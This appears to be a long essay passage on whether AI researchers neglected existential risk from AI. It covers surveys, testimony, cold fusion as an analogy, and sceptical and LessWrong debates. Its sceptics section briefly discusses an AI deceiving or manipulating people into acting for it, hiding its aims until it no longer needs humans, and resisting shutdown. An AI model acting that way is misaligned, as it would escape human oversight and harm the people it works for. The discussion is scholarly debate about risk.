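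The wording makes it hard to tell how many of them worried about losing control of AI. Someone eager for AGI would agree that it should be a priority. A respondent could agree with the statement about catastrophe while thinking of a faulty program in a missile warning system, which doesn't require superhuman intelligence or an AI that rebels.

Respondents were often wrong about one another's views. Michael and colleagues report that respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, and greatly underestimated how many wanted to bring in more insights from neighbouring disciplines. Some of these mistakes concerned questions that people in this part of AI argued about all the time, so similar mistakes would be unsurprising on a subject they avoided in casual conversation.

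But the misjudgements that Michael and colleagues highlight concern scale, benchmarks, linguistics and work across disciplines, not AGI or catastrophe. The guesses would support the idea of a silent group of worried researchers only if they put agreement with the catastrophe statement well below its actual level. The ranges are 20 percentage points wide, so a small error would hardly show. Even a large error would show only that people misjudged their colleagues. Finding out whether that kept anyone quiet would take a further question.

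The sample also has problems. Michael and colleagues based their results on 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Chinese researchers made up 3% of respondents, compared with 9% of members, so the survey could not have measured AI risk's reputation in China well.

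### What experts know about safety research

The Gates interviews and the NLP survey took place before ChatGPT, when a machine learning researcher could still easily miss the debate about AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether ignorance of the debate had mostly disappeared since then. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field asked 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in machine learning how well they knew four terms from safety research, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

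A third of them had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Gates had put this argument about shutdown to people under another name. The least familiar term, at 77%, was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

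(Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Since 63% had at most heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

People who knew AI safety terms were less dismissive of the danger. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

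The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" claim was 0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some of the correlation probably comes from the safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, who know their own field's vocabulary and take its subject seriously. Most of them had taken part in the fellowship programme through which Field ran the survey. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

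People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is more than the share who knew even a little about instrumental convergence by name. Machine learning experts also have gaps in their own field that an image problem wouldn't explain. Forty-one per cent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool for describing how variables depend on each other.

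Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. One was by Stuart Russell on alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner on how quickly AI might advance. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the passages about danger should have made people more worried than the news article did. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance.

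That result counts against the theory of unfamiliarity but doesn't refute it. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes of reading is much less than an hour with Gates, so only a large effect would have shown up.

Some of the participants' comments on the passages show how hard it can be to separate an image from an argument. One complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected that the reasoning smelled like Ray Kurzweil's, and explained that Kurzweil's mistake was to extend a trend in computer chips until they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons, then assume that human-level intelligence would follow. Somebody who had heard only that Kurzweil was a crank might have reacted in the same way with much less reason.

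Respondents also seem to have separated the subject from the way people talk about it. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample held both opinions, which are consistent because people can exaggerate a real risk. But only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and those with no patience for the topic may have ignored the invitation.

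### Greatest worries and estimated probabilities

The largest recent survey appears to show that AI researchers have little interest in human extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers and obtained 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk was the greatest worry in 3.4% of the answers, compared with 5.1% for hype. Malicious use came first, with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

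O'Donovan and colleagues, who work on the social study of science at University College London, call this a corrective to AI safety's attention to long-term, speculative risks. They suggest that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

Some answers about losing control of AI were sorted under headings other than existential risk. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, the development of superintelligent or sentient systems for 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety for 1.6%, and the loss of human agency for 1.0%. Together with the 3% for existential risk, these come to at most 12%, because a single answer could fall under up to three headings. Karanam, the survey's main coder, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because related answers were sorted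 elsewhere, and acknowledged that sorting answers by hand involves subjective judgement. Even if the total were 12%, a large majority would have had a different greatest worry.

Another well-known survey gave a very different impression. AI Impacts, an organisation focused on existential risk, has polled AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In its third poll, in 2023, it asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half of the respondents put the probability at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

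These results are compatible. Imagine a homeowner who thinks her house has a 5% chance of burning down in the next fifty years. When a neighbour asks what worries her most about the house, she mentions the damp in the cellar, which is already there and has to be dealt with this month. If a thousand owners think as she does, none will name fire as their greatest worry, even though they all give it a 5% chance.

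An AI researcher can be concerned about both misinformation and extinction, but the London survey asked people to name only the one thing that worried them most. We therefore can't infer from its 3.4% how many researchers consider extinction a serious possibility. AI Impacts asked people to estimate the chance of one particular event, whether or not they worried about it, so its 5% doesn't measure how many do.

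It seems strange to give human extinction a 5% chance and worry more about fake news. Multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake would put extinction far ahead. Perhaps a person who answers this way worries, as most people do, about what is close and what she can influence. Or perhaps she doesn't quite believe her 5% estimate and gave a small number because the form required an answer.

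AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and 2,778 of them, about one in seven, answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Scientific American reports that he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer" and that the framing itself promoted the idea of an existential threat. If many sceptics reacted as he did, the researchers who answered would have been more worried than the profession as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as people with special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

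The London survey has the same kind of weakness. Only about 7.6% of the people invited started it, and its organisers openly prefer public debate about present harms to speculation about future ones. An open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but for the same reason it records only what comes to mind first.

The London results suggest that researchers' worries depend on what they believe about the technology. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were about five times as likely as those who agreed to worry about hype. This is consistent with researchers staying away mostly because they doubt that AGI is coming. But 5% is still low, so expecting AGI is not enough to make extinction a researcher's main concern.

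In 2024, some AI researchers still used science-fiction films to describe fears they did not share. One respondent, whose concern was malicious use, stressed that they were not worried about a superintelligence going rogue like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. Another complained that people regard AI as an evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Both may have had good reasons for their priorities, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not count how often such comparisons came up.

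### Testimony about ridicule

None of these surveys reports a question about whether fear for their reputation kept researchers away from AI risk. Gates asked what would lead people to work on it, so careers came up only if respondents mentioned them. Michael and colleagues came closest by asking what researchers thought their colleagues believed, which is part of how a bad reputation works, but they didn't ask about consequences. Field asked about knowledge and beliefs, O'Donovan and colleagues about worries, and AI Impacts about probabilities. The survey of American psychology professors described earlier shows that people can be asked directly how much they fear ostracism or damage to their careers, but nobody seems to have asked a large sample of AI researchers such questions.

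The direct evidence about reputation is therefore testimony. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field extinction was "a taboo topic", and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He also said that when he entered the field nobody was really thinking about the risk.

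Krueger's more detailed memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, supports two different explanations, a taboo and a lack of thought. He recalls arriving in Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and thinking that the experts might have good reasons not to worry about extinction, might not have thought about it, or might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity. He concluded that most of them hadn't thought about it, though he also met a few who welcomed replacement.

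Krueger's first memory of raising the subject is of an evening over drinks. A labmate asked what would happen once there was superhuman AI, and Krueger answered that he thought it would "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. They seemed surprised that he had views on the question at all, and he had the impression that they had spent little time on such speculation. The topic itself was evidently not forbidden, since a labmate had raised it, and a less startling answer might have been received better, though one could take the reaction as a small case of ridicule.

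The mood became more hostile when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew wide press coverage. Krueger writes that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and then one of Krueger's supervisors, thought people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". When Bengio sent the research group a radio interview in which he played down the danger, Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion that followed had 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

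That exchange complicates the idea that AI risk's image alone kept researchers away. Bengio dismissed the subject as science fiction, but he still debated its substance at length with Krueger, a master's student. Krueger thought Bengio's arguments were poor (one was that whales have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent). He also believes that other researchers engaged with the topic only because the publicity made them feel they had to defend themselves in public. If so, the sensational coverage that supposedly kept experts away also led some of them to discuss the subject.

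He nevertheless recalls that almost everyone he talked to about it at the time openly mocked him or called him crazy or a fear-monger. He also gives reasons other than ridicule for their attitude. In *Facing AI extinction* he writes that AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments, and that people often dismiss the concern because no safe experiment could definitively tell whether an AI system would kill everyone. Asking for an experiment is a scientific objection, good or not, and a scholar could raise it without caring what anyone thought of her.

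From about 2016 the mockery mostly stopped, and researchers Krueger met at conferences politely changed the subject instead. By then Bengio had softened his position and thought it was probably good that a few people were working on the problem, though he considered other problems more pressing. If ridicule had been the main thing keeping researchers away, one would expect more of them to become curious once it faded, but Krueger found them strangely uninterested. Perhaps they were still avoiding the topic, only more politely. Or perhaps they thought that such machines were a long way off, as many of Gates's interviewees still did six years later.

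Krueger's account may be biased, since he has spent more than a decade trying to persuade his colleagues about AI risk and naturally remembers the ones who laughed. His own career survived his reputation as a doomer, and he became a professor at the university where he had argued with Bengio. That doesn't refute what he told the committee about other people's fears. Researchers who kept quiet to protect their careers, or who left the field, are much less likely to write about their experience.

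## Is a poor reputation a fair reason to ignore the subject?

Even if ridicule did keep some researchers away from AI risk, as Krueger remembers, they may have been right to stay away. Everyone uses reputation to decide what to read, and it is usually a good guide.

If one in a thousand disreputable claims is true, and a proper study of each takes a month, a scholar who ignored reputation would need 83 years to study a thousand of them and could expect to find one true claim. Scholars who instead spend an afternoon asking well-informed colleagues, and rely on the answer, will sometimes miss something important, but they will get their own work done.

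Price accepts much of this. He writes that far more fringe proposals have failed than have later won acceptance, and that reputation traps help to keep ordinary science stable. A bet he made shows both the value and the limits of judging claims by reputation. In 2011 a team of physicists in Italy reported particles that travelled faster than light, and an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. Price bet a physicist friend a dinner that Rossi's claim was the less improbable, because it would overturn less physics. The friend favoured the particles, because respectable scientists had measured them. The particle result was discredited when it emerged that somebody on the team had not tightened an optical lead correctly, and Rossi's shady reputation proved a better guide than the team's good one.

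A poor reputation is a better reason to ignore a subject if experts formed it by examining the evidence than if they picked it up from one another. On cold fusion, the physicist Frank Close could cite "a vast amount of well-established science that says it should be impossible", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m*. Critics of AI risk had no such body of science to show that machines would never outthink people, or would be harmless if they did. They could say that such machines seemed a long way off, but that was a good reason to neglect the subject only while AI programs worked badly.

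### A low bar for looking

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won a Nobel prize for discovering that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, after other scientists had dismissed the idea. If doctors had listened earlier, patients would presumably have had better treatment. Price thinks such delays are usually tolerable in science, but not when the ignored claim is a warning of catastrophe.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, makes this a general rule. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He wants the title to become as familiar a slogan as "correlation is not causation", so that people who forget the rule have no excuse.

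The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work he draws on, argues that when people are uncertain, we hold them responsible for considering what will happen if they are wrong. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms so that they don't send home a patient who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go so that they convict fewer innocent ones. The same amount of doubt can therefore justify different decisions. Douglas rejects exempting scientists from this duty because she wants to hold them to the same standards as everyone else.

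Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in 1986, engineers at the supplier of its booster seals warned that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials reacted with disdain, the supplier's managers overruled the engineers, and the seven people on board died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

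He admits that the comparison with AI is imperfect. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the system they expected to fail, and it was due to launch the next morning, whereas nobody has yet designed the AI that people fear. Hindsight is also a problem, because we remember these engineers for being right, and commissions don't investigate warnings that came to nothing.

The emergency room is a better comparison, because doctors there have a low bar for running tests but don't operate on everyone they test. Price and Connelly (2023) note in *Nature and the Machines* that many healthy people with mild chest pain get heart traces and blood tests.

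### What an inquiry is worth

Even a very unlikely danger can deserve a study. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a $10 million inquiry would lead to precautions that avert 1% of the loss, or $100 billion, if the danger is real. If the danger isn't real, the $10 million is wasted.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. The inquiry can be expected to save p × $100 billion, which is more than it costs when

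p > $10 million ÷ $100 billion = 1 in 10,000.

A researcher who sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the danger is real should still expect the inquiry to save ten times what it costs. Dismissing it because the idea sounds silly would be a mistake, since an idea that is probably false can still be worth checking.

The 1% matters as much as the probability, though, and is easier to overlook. If the inquiry would avert only 0.001% of the loss, it would save $100 million, and p would have to exceed 1 in 10. A fraction that small could excuse some of the early neglect of AI risk. Even if the danger was real, an inquiry in Good's day might have taught researchers very little that would help later, because nobody had a machine remotely like the ones that worried him.

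The same calculation would also justify studying many other claims. Suppose 1,000 fringe warnings each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being true, and an inquiry into each would cost and save the same amounts as before. Studying them all would cost $10 billion and save an expected $20 billion, but there is about an 82% chance that every warning is false and the $10 billion saves nothing. If the true chance is 1 in 50,000, the expected saving is only $2 billion, less than the cost.

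Nobody can reliably tell 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 50,000 for an event that has never happened. People who guess will set some of these probabilities too high, and the claims they overrate are the ones most likely to pass. All the important numbers in my invented sum are assumptions, and *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of human extinction, rightly asks scholars to be open about the moral and empirical assumptions in their analyses.

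The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability needed to justify an inquiry. If the loss is infinite, the calculation stops being useful, because it would justify funding research into any story of universal doom, however unlikely. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine, compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because hell would be infinitely bad. Using a finite loss avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the figure.

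A danger can also be worth investigating without being likely enough to justify action. Suppose a government could avert the whole $10 trillion loss by halting a technology, at a cost of $1 trillion. The halt is worth its cost only if the danger has more than a 1 in 10 chance of being real, a thousand times the chance that justified the inquiry. Neither the size of the loss nor the cost of the halt is evidence that the danger is real.

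Price doesn't always separate these decisions. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten humanity. That is a standard for launching a technology rather than studying one, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a new technology met it.

### Cold fusion

In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons passed electricity through heavy water with palladium electrodes and reported more energy than they had put in. Many laboratories failed to repeat the result. In a 2015 essay, Price argued that scientists should look again, because a wasted investigation would do little harm, whereas ignoring a real source of clean energy could do a great deal. He therefore suggested a prize for the first reliable replication.

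Price also thought the field would soon be mainstream, partly because of Rossi. Swedish and Italian physicists had tested Rossi's device and reported far more heat than chemistry could explain, and a larger version was being tested in Florida. The expert appointed to assess the Florida test reported great success, but Rossi's American backer, Industrial Heat, was not convinced and refused to pay him an $89 million fee. Rossi sued, and the two sides settled in 2017. By 2019 Price had conceded that Rossi had not produced convincing evidence, and that there were signs of dishonesty.

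Price had bet, at long odds, that Rossi or a second inventor, Robert Godes, would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In 2019, the three physicists judging the bets ruled against him on both men. Some of his critics had links to the rationalist community, many of whose members complain that outsiders dismiss AI risk without reading the arguments. These critics were right about the two inventors, but they had shown no interest when Price offered to introduce them to cold fusion researchers who worked nearby.

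Meanwhile, Google had paid for the kind of investigation he wanted. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), about 30 researchers shared $10 million, and they kept the project so quiet that some members of the lead chemist's research group didn't know about it. They tested 420 samples of nickel powder for excess heat and found none. Another group repeated an experiment in which Los Alamos scientists had reported tritium, a by-product of fusion, and saw no increase. The team also tried to load palladium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In several dozen attempts, they passed the level that believers say the reaction needs only twice.

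In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) reported that their efforts had "yet to yield any evidence of such an effect". They did not rule out cold fusion, because they had rarely managed to create the conditions in which it was supposed to occur.

This outcome partly supports Price's argument. The inquiry cost little for a company of Google's size, gave scientists better instruments for measuring heat, and replaced some hearsay with data. Price is also right that a decision to look can be sound even if the search finds nothing, just as a reckless driver is at fault even if he hits nobody.

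But the result should also have made cold fusion less credible. Suppose someone gave it a 5% chance of being real, the level at which Price thought any such idea deserved serious attention, and gave Google's programme an even chance of detecting a real effect. After the failure, the chance that cold fusion is real falls to about 2.6%. Ten such failures, if independent, would bring it below 1 in 10,000. Anyone willing to investigate unlikely ideas needs a rule like this for when to stop, because believers can always ask for one more experiment.

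Price grew more confident instead. By January 2022 he gave at least 80% credence to a Japanese company's claim to be producing heat that chemistry couldn't explain. His reasons included the company's industrial partners and a long record of positive reports from other laboratories. Still, he had started by asking scientists to consider an unlikely idea and ended up believing it, even though the best-known independent test had found nothing. People who begin to study AI risk because the stakes are high could likewise come to believe in it without better evidence.

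Cold fusion is easier to check than AI risk because a calorimeter can show whether an experiment produces excess heat. AI risk has no such decisive test, as critics point out, so researchers can only check parts of the argument, such as whether current AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off.

### *Nature*'s editorial

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" gave two reasons for dropping the subject. It argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race for them, which benefits technology companies and weakens the case for regulating those companies. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while others are left out.

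*Nature*'s editors thought AI risk was getting too much attention, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint that its image keeps it out of serious discussion. Neither of their reasons bears on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, complained that the editorial dismissed the concern "pretty summarily, without engagement", and sided with those worried about AI on this point.

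Price and Connelly, past and present leaders of the Cambridge centre for existential risk, replied that people can worry about two things at once. They also argued that Nature couldn't have the expertise to rule out a danger that some of the field's leading scientists took seriously. Ruling it out would require a degree of certainty that nobody had reached, and they called the dismissal irresponsible.

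That is a good answer to anyone who says the risk is too silly to study, but a weaker one to the editors' worry about an arms race. If talk of doomsday makes governments hurry to build dangerous systems, people who take the danger seriously have a strong reason to be careful about such talk. Price's low bar for taking a risk seriously applies to that possibility too.

Whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms is a question of fact. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that the two compete only if they share a fixed supply of attention. Interest in one may instead increase interest in the consequences of AI generally. He cites a 2023 study that found that attention and resources for work on present harms rose after that spring's burst of publicity about extinction, and an experiment in which people who had read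 about AI safety became more willing to support action on present harms. Häggström, who is sympathetic to AI safety, admits that the evidence is preliminary and that many other things could have caused the rise.

Brauner and Chan go further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that work on today's problems could also help prevent extinction. If so, a university department would have to choose between the two less often than the editorial implies.

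### Sceptics who dispute the argument

Some critics do use the subject's image against it. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, warned about its dangers in 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Häggström replies to such remarks that a moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920. But much else that sounded like science fiction in 1920 never happened, so the resemblance doesn't show whether a prediction is right.

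He also complains that those who dismiss the danger on ethical grounds rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, and he suggests psychological reasons for their attitude, though he admits these are speculative. But several sceptics have explained their objections at length.

Richards and colleagues, three Montreal academics and a Google vice president, dispute the claim that an AI more intelligent than people would drive them extinct. They point out that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. For example, the spread of plants in the Devonian period changed the atmosphere and helped kill off many animals. In their view, one species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it or ruining its environment, and AI can't do any of these by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and raw materials, so they argue that a superintelligent machine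 would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which people would foresee and have many chances to intervene in.

Richards and colleagues' argument is partly out of date. They wrote that AI systems of the time were easily fooled and sometimes failed at basic inferences about cause and effect. AI has since become much better at mathematics, programming and long tasks that it carries out alone, but their case didn't rest on those earlier failures. Their point about AI's physical dependence on people has held up better, since people still build the data centres, run the mines and repair the power lines.

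But dependence may not protect people as well as Richards and colleagues suggest. A machine that needs human workers has a reason to keep some of them working, but not to leave them in charge. Häggström argues that an AI without robots could deceive and persuade people into acting for it, and he mentions early tests in which GPT-4 misled people. Richards and colleagues foresaw this objection and recommended training people to resist manipulation, as companies now do with fraudulent emails. Their checkpoints are also less reassuring if a machine hides its aims until it no longer needs help, or if governments ignore the warning signs because automation is profitable.

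Their second argument is that researchers who really believed AI might plausibly kill everyone would stop all AI research at once. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) puts the same challenge to the company leaders who signed a public statement about extinction that May, and says they should shut down their data centres if they think the danger is close. That is a fair challenge to the companies, but a professor who gives extinction a 5% chance can answer it more easily, because she can't stop the research alone and may think safety work is the most useful thing she can do.

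Richards and colleagues say that extinction from AI is not impossible and that some research on it is worthwhile, but they reject the idea that it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, offer the most developed sceptical position of recent years. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

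The prediction relies on the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. In slides on the paper, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as a large language model, from the products companies build with it, such as a code editor, and from the slower changes in how people work. A model can do very well on tests while the products built on it are of little use. If society absorbs AI over decades, as it did electricity, people will have time to notice and correct problems.

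The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts rapid progress, disputes six of their claims. These include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but the developer can use it the same day on its own computers, perhaps to build the next one. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to doubt that a developer could lose control of a system in its own laboratory.

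Another critic, oliviahelens, grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. A version for LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that events have already falsified some of their essay's claims, and names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. But a sceptic who misjudges how soon a machine will manage some task can still be right about how long institutions take to change.

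This is a disagreement about how technology spreads and how much control people will keep, and it doesn't look like embarrassment about science fiction. Better evidence could change minds on either side. The disagreement also affects what people should do. According to oliviahelens's summary of their policy advice, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main aim and to strengthen society's ability to withstand shocks. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A university can fund research into the danger without deciding who is right, but a government considering a halt to AI development has to decide, because a halt would be very expensive if the sceptics are right.

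## Should advocates tone down what they say?

A softer tone might win over people who dislike the speaker and never consider the arguments. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a mathematics graduate student writing as multifoliaterose, describes a number of such people. They were smart, and the student wished they would take existential risk more seriously, but most of those who had heard of Eliezer Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. The student believed that hearing of him had made them less inclined to think about the subject.

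According to the student, a listener who hears a claim she finds incredible thinks less of the man who made it. If she knows that he also campaigns against existential risk, she thinks a little less of that cause too, perhaps without noticing. Her reaction is stronger if he seems to want attention or status. Her colleagues, who may never have heard the claim, then avoid the subject because they don't want to be associated with people like him. This can happen even if the claim is true, so the student concluded that a speaker with little credibility can increase the risk he warns about.

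The student's example was Yudkowsky's remark about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. One colleague would become responsible for "seeing the planet through to safety", and another would have to recognise a second Yudkowsky if one turned up. Readers could easily take this to mean that his work mattered more than almost anybody else's, which they had no way of checking. The student thought such remarks did so much damage that donations to MIRI probably did more harm than good, and that donors should withhold their money and tell MIRI it would get it only if its staff took great care not to make claims that people find incredible.

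Yudkowsky's remark was about his own importance, not about how dangerous AI is. The student did not ask anyone to understate how likely they thought extinction was. Someone can say that AI may kill everyone without claiming to be one of the few people who can prevent it. Much of the later argument about tone conflates these two claims.

### The replies on LessWrong

Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at MIRI, agreed that it had done the cause some harm but thought its overall effect was good. Yudkowsky replied that he would "rather have a few really good rationalists as allies" than a lot of mediocre ones who think the idea is cool and do nothing about it. He said he was concerned with the top 5% of people rather than the average.

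This is a reasonable policy if the people who put up with grand claims are also the ones best able to do the research. The student doubted that they were, because most people the student knew of similar intelligence were much less open to strange ideas. A mathematician who dismisses Yudkowsky too quickly may still be good at mathematics. But Yudkowsky also attracted some people. One reader became interested in AI risk only because his essays on rationality seemed to be by somebody who knew how to think. The student accepted that such readers existed and argued only that Yudkowsky's outlandish claims put people off on average, though nobody had counted how many people were attracted or put off.

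Another reader thought a softer message would be dishonest and also fail. This reader used to wince during recordings of Yudkowsky's debates whenever he came to a belief that sounded mad, expecting him to back away from it. Each time, he stated it plainly and sounded quite reasonable. The reader would have felt a bit sickened and stopped listening if Yudkowsky had offered a more acceptable argument that he didn't believe.

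The student answered a similar charge some weeks later in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. People can choose the order in which they state their beliefs. Someone who gives her reasons before her conclusion will sound less certain than someone who opens with the conclusion, but she hasn't lied, and her listeners can follow her reasoning.

Some readers thought the student had understated the problem. In a recent quarrel on LessWrong, Yudkowsky had deleted a post by a member called Roko, who then left. One newcomer wrote that someone who knew the site only from that episode would be irrational not to suspect "some loony cult thing". Others then compared the community with published checklists for recognising cults and disagreed about the result.

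One reader agreed that MIRI had an image problem but thought it came from two worse problems, that MIRI had not justified its claims well enough and that it had too little contact with professional science. People who study epidemics make a better impression because they have already faced serious criticism from referees and funding bodies by the time they speak in public. If this reader was right, more modest language would only have hidden these problems.

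The student's own campaign went badly, partly for the reasons the student had given. The posts appeared during MIRI's Singularity Summit, when its staff were too busy to reply, and some readers took this for an ambush. The student criticised without praising, got upset with people who objected, and announced very low confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving any reasons. Long conversations with Shulman afterwards showed that the student had misunderstood some of MIRI's policies and hadn't known about some of its work. In 2014 the student added a correction to the original post, saying the post had rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of MIRI. The student still thought the concerns were legitimate, but less important than they had seemed and no longer true of MIRI.

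### Karnofsky's objections

Some people kept their distance from MIRI for reasons other than fear of looking silly. GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator, called it "a shame that many laugh off" discussion of AI's dangers, but did not think MIRI was a strong choice for donors. Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's directors, explained its reasons over the next two years.

When Karnofsky interviewed MIRI's staff in 2011, he told them the famous people who ought to know better "mostly seem to ignore your arguments", and that the ones he knew personally disagreed with MIRI for the same reasons he did. The staff named two impressive supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal and hadn't found one.

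Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements from MIRI. He thought that if its people had rare insight into AI, they should be able to invent something harmless and useful, such as better speech recognition. They were reluctant because general knowledge about how to build AI might help somebody build a dangerous one. Their reluctance was consistent with their beliefs, but it made MIRI hard to judge, because outsiders could not easily tell whether it was withholding its best results or had none.

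In another exchange that year (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, the lead developer of AGI at Google, who had told other AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

Karnofsky (2012) explained his objections at length on LessWrong, and the main ones were to MIRI's argument. He asked readers to imagine that MIRI had designed a superintelligent machine with goals meant to be good for humanity, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the case for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if MIRI switched it on. He reasoned that the proof might define safety incorrectly, that the machine's model of the world might be wrong, and that nobody would have tested the theory beforehand.

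He also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. Karnofsky called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would carry out the plan itself. Practically all software worked as a tool, so he thought people should expect advanced AI to do the same. (AI companies have since put a great deal of effort into building agents, so MIRI's expectations have held up better than his on this point.)

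Karnofsky's other complaints were about the organisation. Few impressive people had endorsed it. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. He thought this made them worse at their work, because when outsiders rejected their arguments, they tended to blame the outsiders' reasoning instead of re-examining their own. The student had formed much the same impression from writing to Michael Vassar of MIRI, but acknowledged that it might be a misunderstanding.

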